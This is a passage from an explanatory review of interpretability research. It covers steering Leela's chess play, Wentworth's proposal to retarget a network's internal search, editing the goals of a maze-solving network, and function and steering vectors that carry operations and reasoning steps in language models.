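Even when the look-ahead works, it doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to the activations after each layer to see which move the network would have made if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, this produced the winning move at an intermediate layer, but the network's final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using the same filters that yielded 23,601 solved ones.

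The look-ahead was still present. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But in 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela made a quiet move where the solution usually called for a sacrifice. Leela also has a separate output that estimates who will win, and in 97% of cases it gave better winning chances after the correct move than after the move Leela chose.

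Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. They computed a steering vector that made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats and added it at layer 13. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The edit couldn't have changed the head that carries future moves back to the present, because that head comes before layer 13. At the best setting, the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost.

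An auditor who had found only the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted the sacrifice in these positions. The safe-play explanation is less certain. The same steering solved 34.4% of the puzzles that Leela had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general push towards aggressive moves, which chess puzzles tend to reward.

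## Changing the goal of a maze-solving network

The edits to the Sokoban network's plan sent a box along a different route towards the same targets. A more ambitious edit would change the network's goal and leave its planning procedure alone. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposed this strategy, called "Just Retarget the Search", as a way to make an advanced AI system pursue the aims its designers intend.

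The engineer first finds the system's internal concept of the intended target, such as what the user wants, and then finds the internal process that searches for ways to reach a target. Finally, the engineer rewires that process, or sets its input, so that it works towards the chosen concept.

The proposal assumes that training produces a general-purpose search, which can be given different targets much as a route planner can be given different destinations. It also assumes the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, roughly that a trained system forms many of the same concepts as people do, so that its concepts include the intended target.

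If both assumptions hold, the engineer can set the system's mesa-objective directly. That would remove the *inner alignment* problem, which Hubinger and colleagues described as the risk that a network searches competently for the wrong thing. The engineer would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The engineer would probably have to compose the target from several internal concepts, and might have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting when the search is only partly formed. Wentworth argues that if either assumption fails, many rival schemes probably fail too, or the system may not be very dangerous.

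### Would the heuristics follow the new goal?

In the comments on Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that the first assumption was probably false for the systems that matter. He argued that it is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments, and that search is inefficient. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then how it generates those plans matters more than how it chooses among them, and changing the target of the final comparison might not change how it generates them.

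Wentworth answered that search needn't mean trying everything. The standard algorithm A*, for example, explores the most promising partial routes first. It ranks each square x by

f(x) = g(x) + h(x),

where g is the number of steps taken to reach x and h is a *heuristic*, an estimate of the steps still to go. Shah's response was that retargeting A* means changing the heuristic as well as the goal, and that powerful heuristics are likely to be specific to one goal.

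A corridor with squares numbered 0 to 10 shows the problem. The search starts at square 5 and the goal is at square 10. Suppose the program stores its heuristic h as a table of each square's distance to square 10, and an engineer moves the goal to square 0 without updating the table. Square 6 has f = 1 + 4 = 5 and square 4 has f = 1 + 6 = 7, so the search goes right. Every square up to 10 also has f = 5, so the program explores the whole right half before stepping left. It eventually reaches the new goal, but in a large maze it might run out of time.

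If the program instead calculates h as the distance between x and the goal, the heuristic updates automatically when the goal changes. Wentworth expects trained systems to have heuristics more like this one. Straight-line distance comes from ignoring the maze's walls, and it works for any two points. A system might have general methods for producing such shortcuts, along with others that depend on the environment but not on the goal.

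Another commenter thought competition would favour specialised systems. The chess engine Stockfish combines search with heuristics for judging which moves are likely to win. If someone asked it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, the search would still run, but those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. A retargeted system might therefore lose to rivals that had kept their specialised skills.

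Shah and Wentworth came closer to agreement once they specified the architecture. Wentworth had in mind a search routine that calls itself to solve subproblems, as a route planner might first look for a way to an intermediate city. An engineer would retarget only the outermost call, and the routine would still generate its own subproblems. Shah accepted that a trained system could work this way and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail, but still expected real systems to be tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role. Murphy thought that reliably detecting a network's goal would be valuable even if developers couldn't replace it, since they could restart training when they found a bad one.

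### A network with more than one goal

The year after the proposal, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, which has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers, to steer a mouse to cheese. At each step, the network receives an image of the whole maze and chooses a direction. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined a similar agent that learned to reach red things instead of doors, but this network acquired both goals.

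To find out what decides between them, Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner part ways at a *decision square*. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model with three inputs predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
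- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as any of these grew. The effect of the third, straight-line distance, is surprising because an agent that planned the shortest route would have no reason to use it once it knew the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it. The evidence for that is thin, because dropping the third input lowers accuracy by less than a point, and in four of 13 related networks its effect was zero or in the opposite direction.

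### The cheese-tracking channels

About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids while moving the cheese around and found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was.

They tested these channels by patching, which means replacing their values with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, patching should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, patching changed the network's preferred move at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore carry the position of the cheese, but also something else that affects the mouse's choices.

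The effect is less clear when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Replacing the channels' values changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place, so most of the change had nothing to do with where the cheese was. For 11 channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the position of the cheese made no clear difference. The test at decision squares is more informative because this average includes many squares where only one move makes sense.

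### One activation set to +5.5

Mini and colleagues then chose a target square in the maze and manually set the matching entry in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5. They left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. A target 20 squares across and 10 up on the 25-by-25 game board, for example, corresponds to an entry about 13 across and 6 up. In many mazes the mouse went to the target and ignored the real cheese, but in others it ignored the target, much as it sometimes ignores cheese when the network is unedited.

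To measure the effect, they took the shortest path from the start to each square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of its n moves:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes for this test so that its location would not influence the network's path. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set the matching entry to +1.0 in all 11 channels.

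These figures describe a typical step rather than the chance of reaching the target, because the geometric mean removes the effect of path length. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would reach the end without a wrong move about 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so about 2.6% of the time. The mouse might also arrive after a detour, which the score doesn't count. The averages also combine squares that were easy to target with others that were hardly reachable.

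The easy squares lie on or near the path from the mouse's starting point at the bottom left to the top-right corner, where the unedited network tends to go anyway. Scores were lower for targets further from this path and in larger mazes. The edit still raised the average score above the unedited network's at every distance from the path. But when Mini and colleagues patched in the channels from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually still went to the top right.

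Actually putting cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track cheese outside the 11 channels.

### Combining runs of the network

The other method needs no knowledge of individual channels. Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the start both times. They subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese to get a *cheese vector*, then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step.

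At the starting square this is bound to work, since

with cheese − (with cheese − without cheese) = without cheese.

Subtracting the vector gives the later layers exactly what they would receive in a maze without cheese. This match is guaranteed only until the mouse moves, because the activations depend on its position. Even so, across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding it made no difference.

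They made a *top-right vector* in a similar way, by opening a path to the extreme top-right corner and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the modified one. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. In one example, they added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, and both effects appeared.

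### Redundant, distributed and retargetable

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as redundant, distributed and retargetable. That they are retargetable is encouraging for Wentworth's proposal, because it means at least part of the target can be separated from the skill of reaching it. Nobody designed this network to have a goal that could be set from outside, yet changing one number inside it can send the mouse somewhere new, and the layers that choose its moves still work well enough to get it there.

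Editing channel 55 leaves ten other known copies of the cheese's position unchanged, as well as mechanisms that nobody has found. If those still point to the real cheese, they can compete with the edit. The network's attraction to the top right is a separate goal, and which goal it follows depends on the maze. There may be no single place where an engineer could set the target, as there is in the outermost call of a search routine.

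The pattern of the edit's failures also fits Shah's objection. The edit works best near the route that training rewarded and worst far from it, as expected if the network's skills were partly specialised for reaching the top right. But the experiments don't show that the network searches at all. A network that moved towards high values in certain channels, and had learned which turns usually lead there, might respond to the edit in the same way.

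### Reflexes in a survival game

Thomas Bush, lead author of the Sokoban study in which a box or player was made to take a longer route, looked for a retargetable search in a more varied setting. In *Searching for Goals*, he studied an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools, and earns rewards for increasingly complex achievements. Early achievements help with later ones, so the game seemed likely to encourage long-term reasoning that could serve many goals. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights that read a record of its recent observations and trained for a billion steps.

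Bush first trained linear probes to identify which of several candidate goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained directly on the agent's observations, because what the agent can see and what it is carrying usually make the next sensible goal obvious. When Bush steered the agent with the probes' vectors, it did not switch goals.

Bush concludes that the agent doesn't seem to represent its goals explicitly. The comparison of probes is weak support for that, since the two kinds of probe would do equally well even if the network computed a goal from its observations, stored it and used it. The failed steering is better evidence, although the agent might store its goals in a form that linear probes don't capture.

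Editing the weights worked better. Bush trained the agent for 50 million more steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and penalised large changes to the weights. Bush then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the retrained agent. The goals transferred this way included making torches and building bridges across water.

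This shows that changing a small part of the network can redirect its behaviour, but the new goal came from more training, not from an engineer finding and replacing the old one. The penalty on large changes also encouraged compact edits. The scores measure success at the new goal, so they can't show whether the rest of the agent's play was unaffected.

Bush interprets the results as partly retargetable reflexes. Training the agent to gather coal may only strengthen habits that already took over when coal was nearby, without any long-term plan. Each goal also seemed to have its own set of weights, and Bush found no common set that could be redirected to an arbitrary goal. This is much closer to what Shah expected than to what Wentworth hoped for. However, Bush calls the weight experiments inconclusive and suggests that agents built on language models might be easier to retarget, because they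 may have learned goals about almost anything from their training text.

### A new goal or a mistaken location

Even if the +5.5 edit worked perfectly, it would still be unclear what the edit had changed. The mouse's goal may now be the target square, or the mouse may still be seeking cheese, with the network treating that square as the cheese's location. Both explanations predict the same route.

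The second kind of description fits the cheese vector better. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, though not in every maze. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. If the vector carried a general desire for cheese, the location shouldn't matter, and adding the vector should make the mouse pursue cheese more strongly. If it carries the information that cheese is at a certain spot, adding it gives the network no new information. The top-right vector can be read similarly, since it came from showing the network a maze in which the corner was reachable.

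In this maze the distinction makes little practical difference, and Wentworth's suggested methods include setting the input of a search. The distinction would matter more in a capable system. An agent with a false belief about where the cheese is still wants cheese, and it may correct the mistake when other evidence contradicts it. Many of the targets people care about, such as doing what the user intends, also have no location for the agent to be wrong about.

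To tell whether the +5.5 edit changes where the network registers cheese or makes the target square a goal, a researcher needs a task in which the same information calls for different actions. For example, a mouse could be trained to fetch cheese when a lamp is green and avoid it when the lamp is red. If the researcher makes the edit while the lamp is red, the mouse should avoid the target square in the first case and go to it in the second. The network that Mini and colleagues studied can't be tested this way because it was trained only to reach cheese.

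## Vectors that carry an operation in language models

Through *in-context learning*, a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given the pairs hot–cold and big–small and then the word "fast", a capable model continues with "slow". The prompt doesn't mention opposites, so the model has to infer the operation from the pairs and apply it to a new word. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry information about the operation to the end of the prompt. When they added up those heads' outputs and inserted the sum into the model's activations as it processed unrelated text, the model often gave opposites there too.

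### Extracting a function vector

Todd and colleagues first experimented on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They averaged the residual stream at the last position of many antonym prompts, then added this average at layer 12 while GPT-J processed prompts that contained only a new word. GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads responsible for it.

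They first took each head j and averaged its output a over prompts that demonstrate a task t correctly:

ā(j, t) = average of a(j, p) over the correct prompts p.

The average keeps what the prompts have in common, while the particular words mostly cancel out.

They then shuffled the answers in the examples, giving pairs such as hot–small and big–cold. A shuffled prompt p̃ has the same layout as a correct one but no consistent relation within the pairs, so the model is less likely to answer "slow". The researchers ran the model on p̃, replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measured how much this helped:

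effect(j, p̃) = P(correct answer | p̃, with a(j) set to ā(j, t)) − P(correct answer | p̃).

If the probability of "slow" rose from 0.10 to 0.16, for example, the head's effect on that prompt would be 0.06. The mean over all tasks and shuffled prompts is the head's *average indirect effect*. Todd and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads and summed their average outputs to make a *function vector* for each task:

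v(t) = sum of ā(j, t) over the ten heads.

The researchers used the same ten heads for every task, and only the heads' outputs differed. To use the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, plurals, national capitals and translation into French.

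| Prompt | GPT-J | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| No examples, vector added | 57.5% | 83.8% |
| Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| Shuffled examples, vector added | 90.8% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so GPT-J's 57.5% is the share of those correct answers that the vector restored. On 34 further tasks, with no examples in the prompt, the vectors restored 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

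The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson independently found a similar vector in 2023, which they called a *task vector*. They saved the whole residual stream at the end of an example prompt and replaced the new prompt's residual stream with it, instead of adding the output of selected heads.

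### Where the vectors stop working

A function vector from one prompt layout works in others, though less reliably. Across 20 alternative layouts, Todd and colleagues' vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy on prompts without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%. But Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when extracted from different input formats. Both results can be true because a vector may work in a prompt where the model itself would have produced a different one. Opiełka and colleagues also found heads whose outputs represent a concept more consistently across formats, but these weren't the heads that drive performance on the task.

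Some operations may not have a usable function vector. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) found that function vectors worked well for word tasks in a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model but poorly for rewriting toxic sentences. For turning negative text positive, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction. The vectors did best on tasks where the top 20 heads had large causal effects, which suggests that the method depends on a few heads having most of the causal effect. The choice of layers also mattered, since adding the vector at two middle layers improved performance on the broader rewriting tasks by up to 21%.

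### How single examples add up

Averaging over many prompts hides how the model forms the vector within one prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured the contribution of each example. They restricted attention so that the last position could read only one example and the new word, and recorded the resulting vector vᵢ. They then tried to rebuild the vector for the full prompt as a weighted sum:

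v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

In the language model Gemma 2 2B, the rebuilt vectors were close to the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Adding them to prompts without examples recovered most of the real vectors' effect. Part of this additivity comes from the architecture, since an attention head's output is a weighted sum of what it reads from each position. Less obviously, Wang and colleagues could use the same weights for a whole batch of prompts, regardless of the words in those prompts.

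Each example in a prompt supplies its own version of the operation, but its weight can depend on the other examples. For example, the pair cut–cut fits both "copy the word" and "give the past tense", whereas walk–walked fits only the second. Wang and colleagues built prompts with ten examples, three of them unambiguous. In the intact model, the three unambiguous examples received 61% of the heads' attention to examples. When the researchers blocked attention between examples, that share fell to 32%, close to the 30% that an equal split would give.

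To find out why this helps, the researchers combined the queries and keys from one kind of run with the *values* (the information that heads copy from each position) from the other. Most of the improvement in the function vector came from the queries and keys. Changes to the values sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The surrounding examples therefore mainly affect which pairs the heads read, and affect what the heads copy from them less consistently.

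In most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples damaged the vector much more than replacing the new word did. The exception was capitalisation, where the new word itself helped determine which operation the model should apply, so the operation wasn't independent of its content.

### Finding a negation and finding its scope

Word pairs are an easy test, since the model can apply the operation to a single word. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tests the operation on sentences. One task was to find the negating word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". The other was to find its *scope*, the part of the sentence it applies to, here "call customer service often". The test sentences used combinations of words that didn't occur in the examples.

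With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-J found the negating word in 62.0% of sentences and the newer Qwen3-4B in 64.3%, about the same as a heuristic baseline (64.7%). Accuracy in identifying the scope of the negation depended heavily on the answer format. Qwen3-4B scored 76.0% when asked to write out the scope, 69.8% when asked to bracket it, 32.6% when asked for only its last word, and 0% when asked to label every token with a 0 or a 1.

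Yanaka and Yamamoto then replaced the examples with function vectors or task vectors and tested them on new sentences, using only those that the model had got right with examples. The best vectors restored about 90% of GPT-J's ability to find the negating word and 80% of Qwen3-4B's. For finding the scope, which is the part of the sentence that the word negates, the figure ranged from 0% to 50%.

The models had already answered these same sentences correctly, so a lack of ability can't be the whole explanation. Answer length can't be the whole explanation either, because the vectors also had little effect on GPT-J when the answer was a single word. Task vectors did better on scope than function vectors, perhaps because replacing the residual stream also removes whatever the model has already computed for the new prompt. The good results on negating words also call for some caution, because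 a model that matches a heuristic baseline may be using a heuristic, and the vector may have carried that heuristic.

### Moving an operation from numbers to letters

A stricter test is to extract an operation from one set of symbols and apply it to another with the same structure. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) uses the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p and the four-digit binary strings. Each set has 16 members in a fixed order that wraps round at the end. The operations are "next", "previous" and "mirror", which swaps the first member with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on.

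For each number x, Shan took Qwen2.5-7B's activations when the prompt asked for the previous number and subtracted those when it asked for the next:

Δ(x) = h(previous, x) − h(next, x).

Shan then added this difference to a prompt that asked for the next letter, always using a letter five places further along. For example, the difference for the number 3 went into a prompt about the letter i, at place 8 if a is at place 0. The unedited model should answer j. If the difference carries the operation, the answer should move towards h. If it merely carries the answer "2 instead of 4", it should push the model towards c, the letter at place 2. Shan scored each edit by its *recovery*,

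R = (M(edited) − M(next)) / (M(previous) − M(next)),

where M is the log probability of h minus that of j. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the edit worked as well as asking for the previous letter.

Before looking at the final data, Shan fixed a list of 36 candidates, each a combination of prompt wording, pair of symbol sets and change of operation. A candidate had to pass on a first set of data and again on a second, with a correction for the number of candidates. Five passed on the first set and three on the second, but only one passed on both. That candidate was the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, under one of the two wordings. The opposite change, with the same symbols and wording, passed on the first set and narrowly failed on the second.

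Most of the other candidates weren't tested, so they don't count as evidence against transfer. Shan tested a candidate only if the model could already get at least 14 of 16 answers correct in each task, and only six candidates met this requirement in the second round. Binary strings were rarely testable for this reason.

The successful candidate had a recovery of 0.55. Random vectors of the same length scored about 0.03, and a vector that should do nothing had no effect. But a difference taken from the wrong pair of operations still scored about 0.29, so only about half of the effect was specific to the operation. That specific part was 0.37 in one direction between numbers and letters and 0.16 in the other. Some of the wrong differences may have raised recovery because they also subtracted the activations for "next". Even so, the result is closer to a partial overlap between two procedures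 than to one procedure shared by numbers and letters.

Shan repeated the winning test with different software and got the same numbers, which checks the code but adds no new data. Shan worked alone, recorded the plan privately and tested one model. Shan says the result doesn't replace replication by others or peer review.

### Criteria that move between lists

The filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues found in Llama-70B encode a criterion, such as "is a fruit", in their queries, and patching those queries can transfer the criterion to a new list. Even when the old list contained no fruit, patching made the model choose the fruit in the new list 80% of the time, so the effect does not depend on carrying over a particular fruit. Adding together the queries for "is a fruit" and "is a vehicle" made the model choose an item that satisfied either criterion in 65% of trials. The criterion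 also transferred between languages and list formats.

When the question asked for the first or last matching item in the list, patching the criterion worked within each task but transferred poorly to other tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the queries in these cases mix the criterion with information about the task, so patching carries over part of the old question, though not the items in the old list.

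The filter heads also seem to have a different role from the heads that produce function vectors. Patching the queries of 79 function-vector heads transferred the criterion in only 0.2% of trials, compared with 86% for 79 filter heads. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the function-vector heads, because their known effect comes from their outputs, not their queries.

### Variables in place of words

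The operation should be easiest to separate from its content when the words have no useful meaning. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B examples made of random tokens. The examples followed either the rule ABA, where the third token repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. After two examples, the model completed a third correctly 95% of the time.

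Yang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the tokens in each example and mark the third as an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use these marks to predict whether the missing token is an A or a B.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the token in that role in the incomplete example and copy it.

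They tested this by patching between prompts that have the same answer under different rules. In a shortened version with ordinary words, "dog pen dog, cup map" follows ABA, so the next word is "cup". The prompt "pen dog dog, map cup" follows ABB, and the next word is also "cup". If an activation patched from the second prompt into the first carries a word, the answer should stay "cup". If it carries the role B, the model should repeat the second word of "cup map" and answer "map".

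Patching had the effect predicted for roles at the third token of each example in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. In late layers, a different comparison showed that the heads carried the actual token. Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero, while the control ablations did so only after removing nearly every head. The patching scores are averages over only 20 prompts, but the attention patterns, measured on more than a thousand, also fit the account.

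The roles mostly transferred to new tokens. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were similar mainly when the roles matched, but they also contained some information about the particular token. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the same kind of task to find out when such roles appear. They swapped the average activations for the two roles and measured how often the network then followed the opposite rule. This *flip rate* was close to 100% when the vocabulary was varied. They then tied tokens more and more closely to one role, so that a network could learn, for example, that a certain token is always an A. The flip rate fell from 98% to near zero as the ties grew stronger,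 although every network still answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly.

Networks with the same test scores can therefore differ in whether their procedure is separate from their content, depending largely on the training data. The architecture mattered much less, since even networks without attention developed high flip rates. Training for much longer also raised the flip rate in networks with small vocabularies. Li and Webb's transformers had the first of Yang and colleagues' stages but not the other two. These transformers instead applied the rule by gradually rotating the representations of the two candidate tokens, so different procedures can use the same role.

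### Does the vector hold the procedure?

Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a function reference in programming, which lets a program call a routine without containing the routine's code. In their view, the vector triggers a procedure the model already has.

The antonym task gives a simple reason to think that later layers compute the answer after the vector is added. If adding a fixed vector v were enough to turn the representation of "hot" into that of "cold", the same vector would also have to turn "cold" into "hot". Adding it twice would then change nothing, so v would have to be zero. Something after the addition must therefore treat the two words differently. The vectors also lose most of their effect when researchers add them in late layers, which fits this explanation.

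The antonym vector does more than make certain words more likely. Todd and colleagues built a substitute that favoured the same top 100 words, but it restored only 4.8% of GPT-J's accuracy without examples, compared with 48.2% for the antonym vector.

The ABA task provides more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues found that the heads with the strongest effects as symbolic induction heads were largely the ones that produce function vectors (a correlation of 0.82). They had little overlap with ordinary induction heads, which copy literal sequences (0.13). *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that a single fixed vector roughly replaced the symbolic induction stage when the prompt had no examples, but only if the retrieval heads were available to use it. On this account, the examples in a prompt provide input to a circuit already in the weights.

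But a function vector is more than a label for a stored routine. Todd and colleagues took three operations on a list of countries and combined their vectors to make a fourth:

capital of the last = copy the last + capital of the first − copy the first.

The combined vector gave the right capital 60% of the time in GPT-J, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly and 32% for prompting with ten examples. Parts of the vector seem to specify which item to use and what to do with it, since arbitrary labels wouldn't combine like this. The method failed for other operations, such as translating the last word into French, where the combined vector scored 6% and prompting with ten examples scored 45%.

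A vector may also have to carry details that no stored routine could supply. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) used small transformers that estimate a numerical function from example inputs and outputs. Each prompt has a new random function, so the model can't have memorised it, and a vector that only selected "linear regression" would lack the coefficients. Ordinary function vectors failed here. A version that gave each attention head its own learned weight worked, which suggests that head outputs can carry the details of a function as well as its type. However, the test prompts were longer than any in training, so the original method may have failed partly because it couldn't handle the length.

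The evidence is consistent with the vector selecting a procedure and supplying some of its settings, while the steps are stored in the weights. An auditor who finds the antonym vector can detect or change which operation the model applies, but still has to examine the later layers to learn how the model gets from "fast" to "slow".

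## Reasoning steps and the choice of when to use them

A function vector makes a language model apply one operation, such as giving the opposite of a word. A longer problem needs a series of operations, and something has to determine which comes next. Suppose a model has to find how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. It might set the subgoal of counting the multiples of each, get 33 and 20, and add them to make 53. It might then check its work, notice that it has counted the six multiples of 15 twice, and backtrack to subtract 6, which gives 47. A model that could do each of these steps but didn't check its work would answer 53.

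A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Further training turns some base models into *thinking models*, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. This training often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. Developers can also *distil* a thinking model by training another model to imitate its text. Either kind of training could teach new skills, or it could mainly teach the model when to use skills it already had. In the second case, the skills and the choice of when to use them would come from different stages of training, and researchers might be able to separate them.

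### Steering backtracking and expressed uncertainty

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compares five models distilled from the thinking model DeepSeek-R1 with five similar models that lacked this training. On 100 tasks, the distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per answer and the others averaged 14.4. GPT-4o labeled each sentence by its role. The distilled models spent a larger share of their sentences on backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples, but about the same share on deduction.

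To steer one of these behaviours, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the passages that showed it and subtracted the average over all the text. They included the token just before each passage, where the model switches to the behaviour. They then estimated how much the vector at each layer would change the model's next-token predictions, and chose a layer near the middle of the network where the effect was large. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking or uncertainty produced more of that behaviour, and subtracting it produced less. More backtracking isn't necessarily better, though, and because the researchers measured how much of the text showed the behaviour, these results don't show whether the model backtracked in the right places.

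A vector could also increase backtracking trivially, by making words such as "Wait" more likely. Ward, Lin and colleagues checked for this in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025). They computed a vector from a base model's activations and added it to the thinking model made from that base model. It induced backtracking without directly making those words more likely. Vectors from later layers did make them more likely but were less effective at inducing backtracking. The vector's direction therefore existed before the reasoning training, which apparently gave it a new use.

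*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when a thinking model proposes an answer partway through its reasoning, a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" follows at least half the time, compared with about 2% of the time or less after a final answer. The paper also identifies one direction in the activations for confidence and another for commitment to an answer. The confidence direction could also change the probability of backtracking, yet the two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028. A model's choice to backtrack may therefore depend on more than one internal quantity.

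### One model's skills, another model's timing

If thinking models mainly learn when to use reasoning steps, a base model should reason almost as well as a thinking model when the thinking model determines when to use each step. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built a hybrid of the two models to test this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

They first needed a list of step types, and they wanted to find it without deciding in advance what the types were. They collected 430,122 sentences that thinking models had written in response to exam questions, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds each average x from a learned dictionary of vectors:

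x ≈ Wz + b.

Each column of W is a dictionary entry, b is a constant, and z holds the weight on each entry. At most three numbers in z can be nonzero. Such dictionaries usually have thousands of entries, but Venhoff and colleagues allowed only 5 to 50, so each entry had to cover a broad group of sentences. Between 10 and 20 entries worked reasonably well. A language model read sample sentences for each entry and gave the entry a name, such as "Problem Decomposition" or "Meta-Cognitive Check-ins".

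The groups were fairly stable. When the researchers retrained one 15-entry dictionary with five different random seeds, an average of 93% of the entries matched between any two versions. A person who named the 15 groups without seeing the language model's names agreed with it fully on eight, partly on six and not at all on one. Where they differed, the person tended to name the subject matter ("Calculate physical properties") and the language model the kind of step ("Applying Known Formulas"), so some groups may mix procedure with content.

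The researchers trained one vector for each step type. Adding it to the base model's activations made that model more likely to continue as the thinking model had. They also trained a general vector on random samples of the thinking model's text to capture features common to all of it, such as writing in the first person.

The hybrid then worked as follows:

1. The base model wrote the answer one token at a time.
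2. The thinking model read the text so far, and the dictionary identified the step type most active in its activations.
3. The researchers added the vector for that type to the base model's activations.
4. They tried several strengths and kept the resulting token that the thinking model found most probable.

They scored the hybrid by how much of the gap between the two models it closed:

gap closed = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base).

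The best result in the original version of October 2025 came from the base model Qwen2.5-32B and the thinking model QwQ-32B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The base model solved 63.4%, the thinking model 86.4% and the hybrid 84.4%, so the hybrid closed 91% of the 23-point gap. The researchers steered only 12% of the tokens. But with Llama-3.1-8B and a model distilled from R1, the hybrid closed just 3.5% of a 52-point gap.

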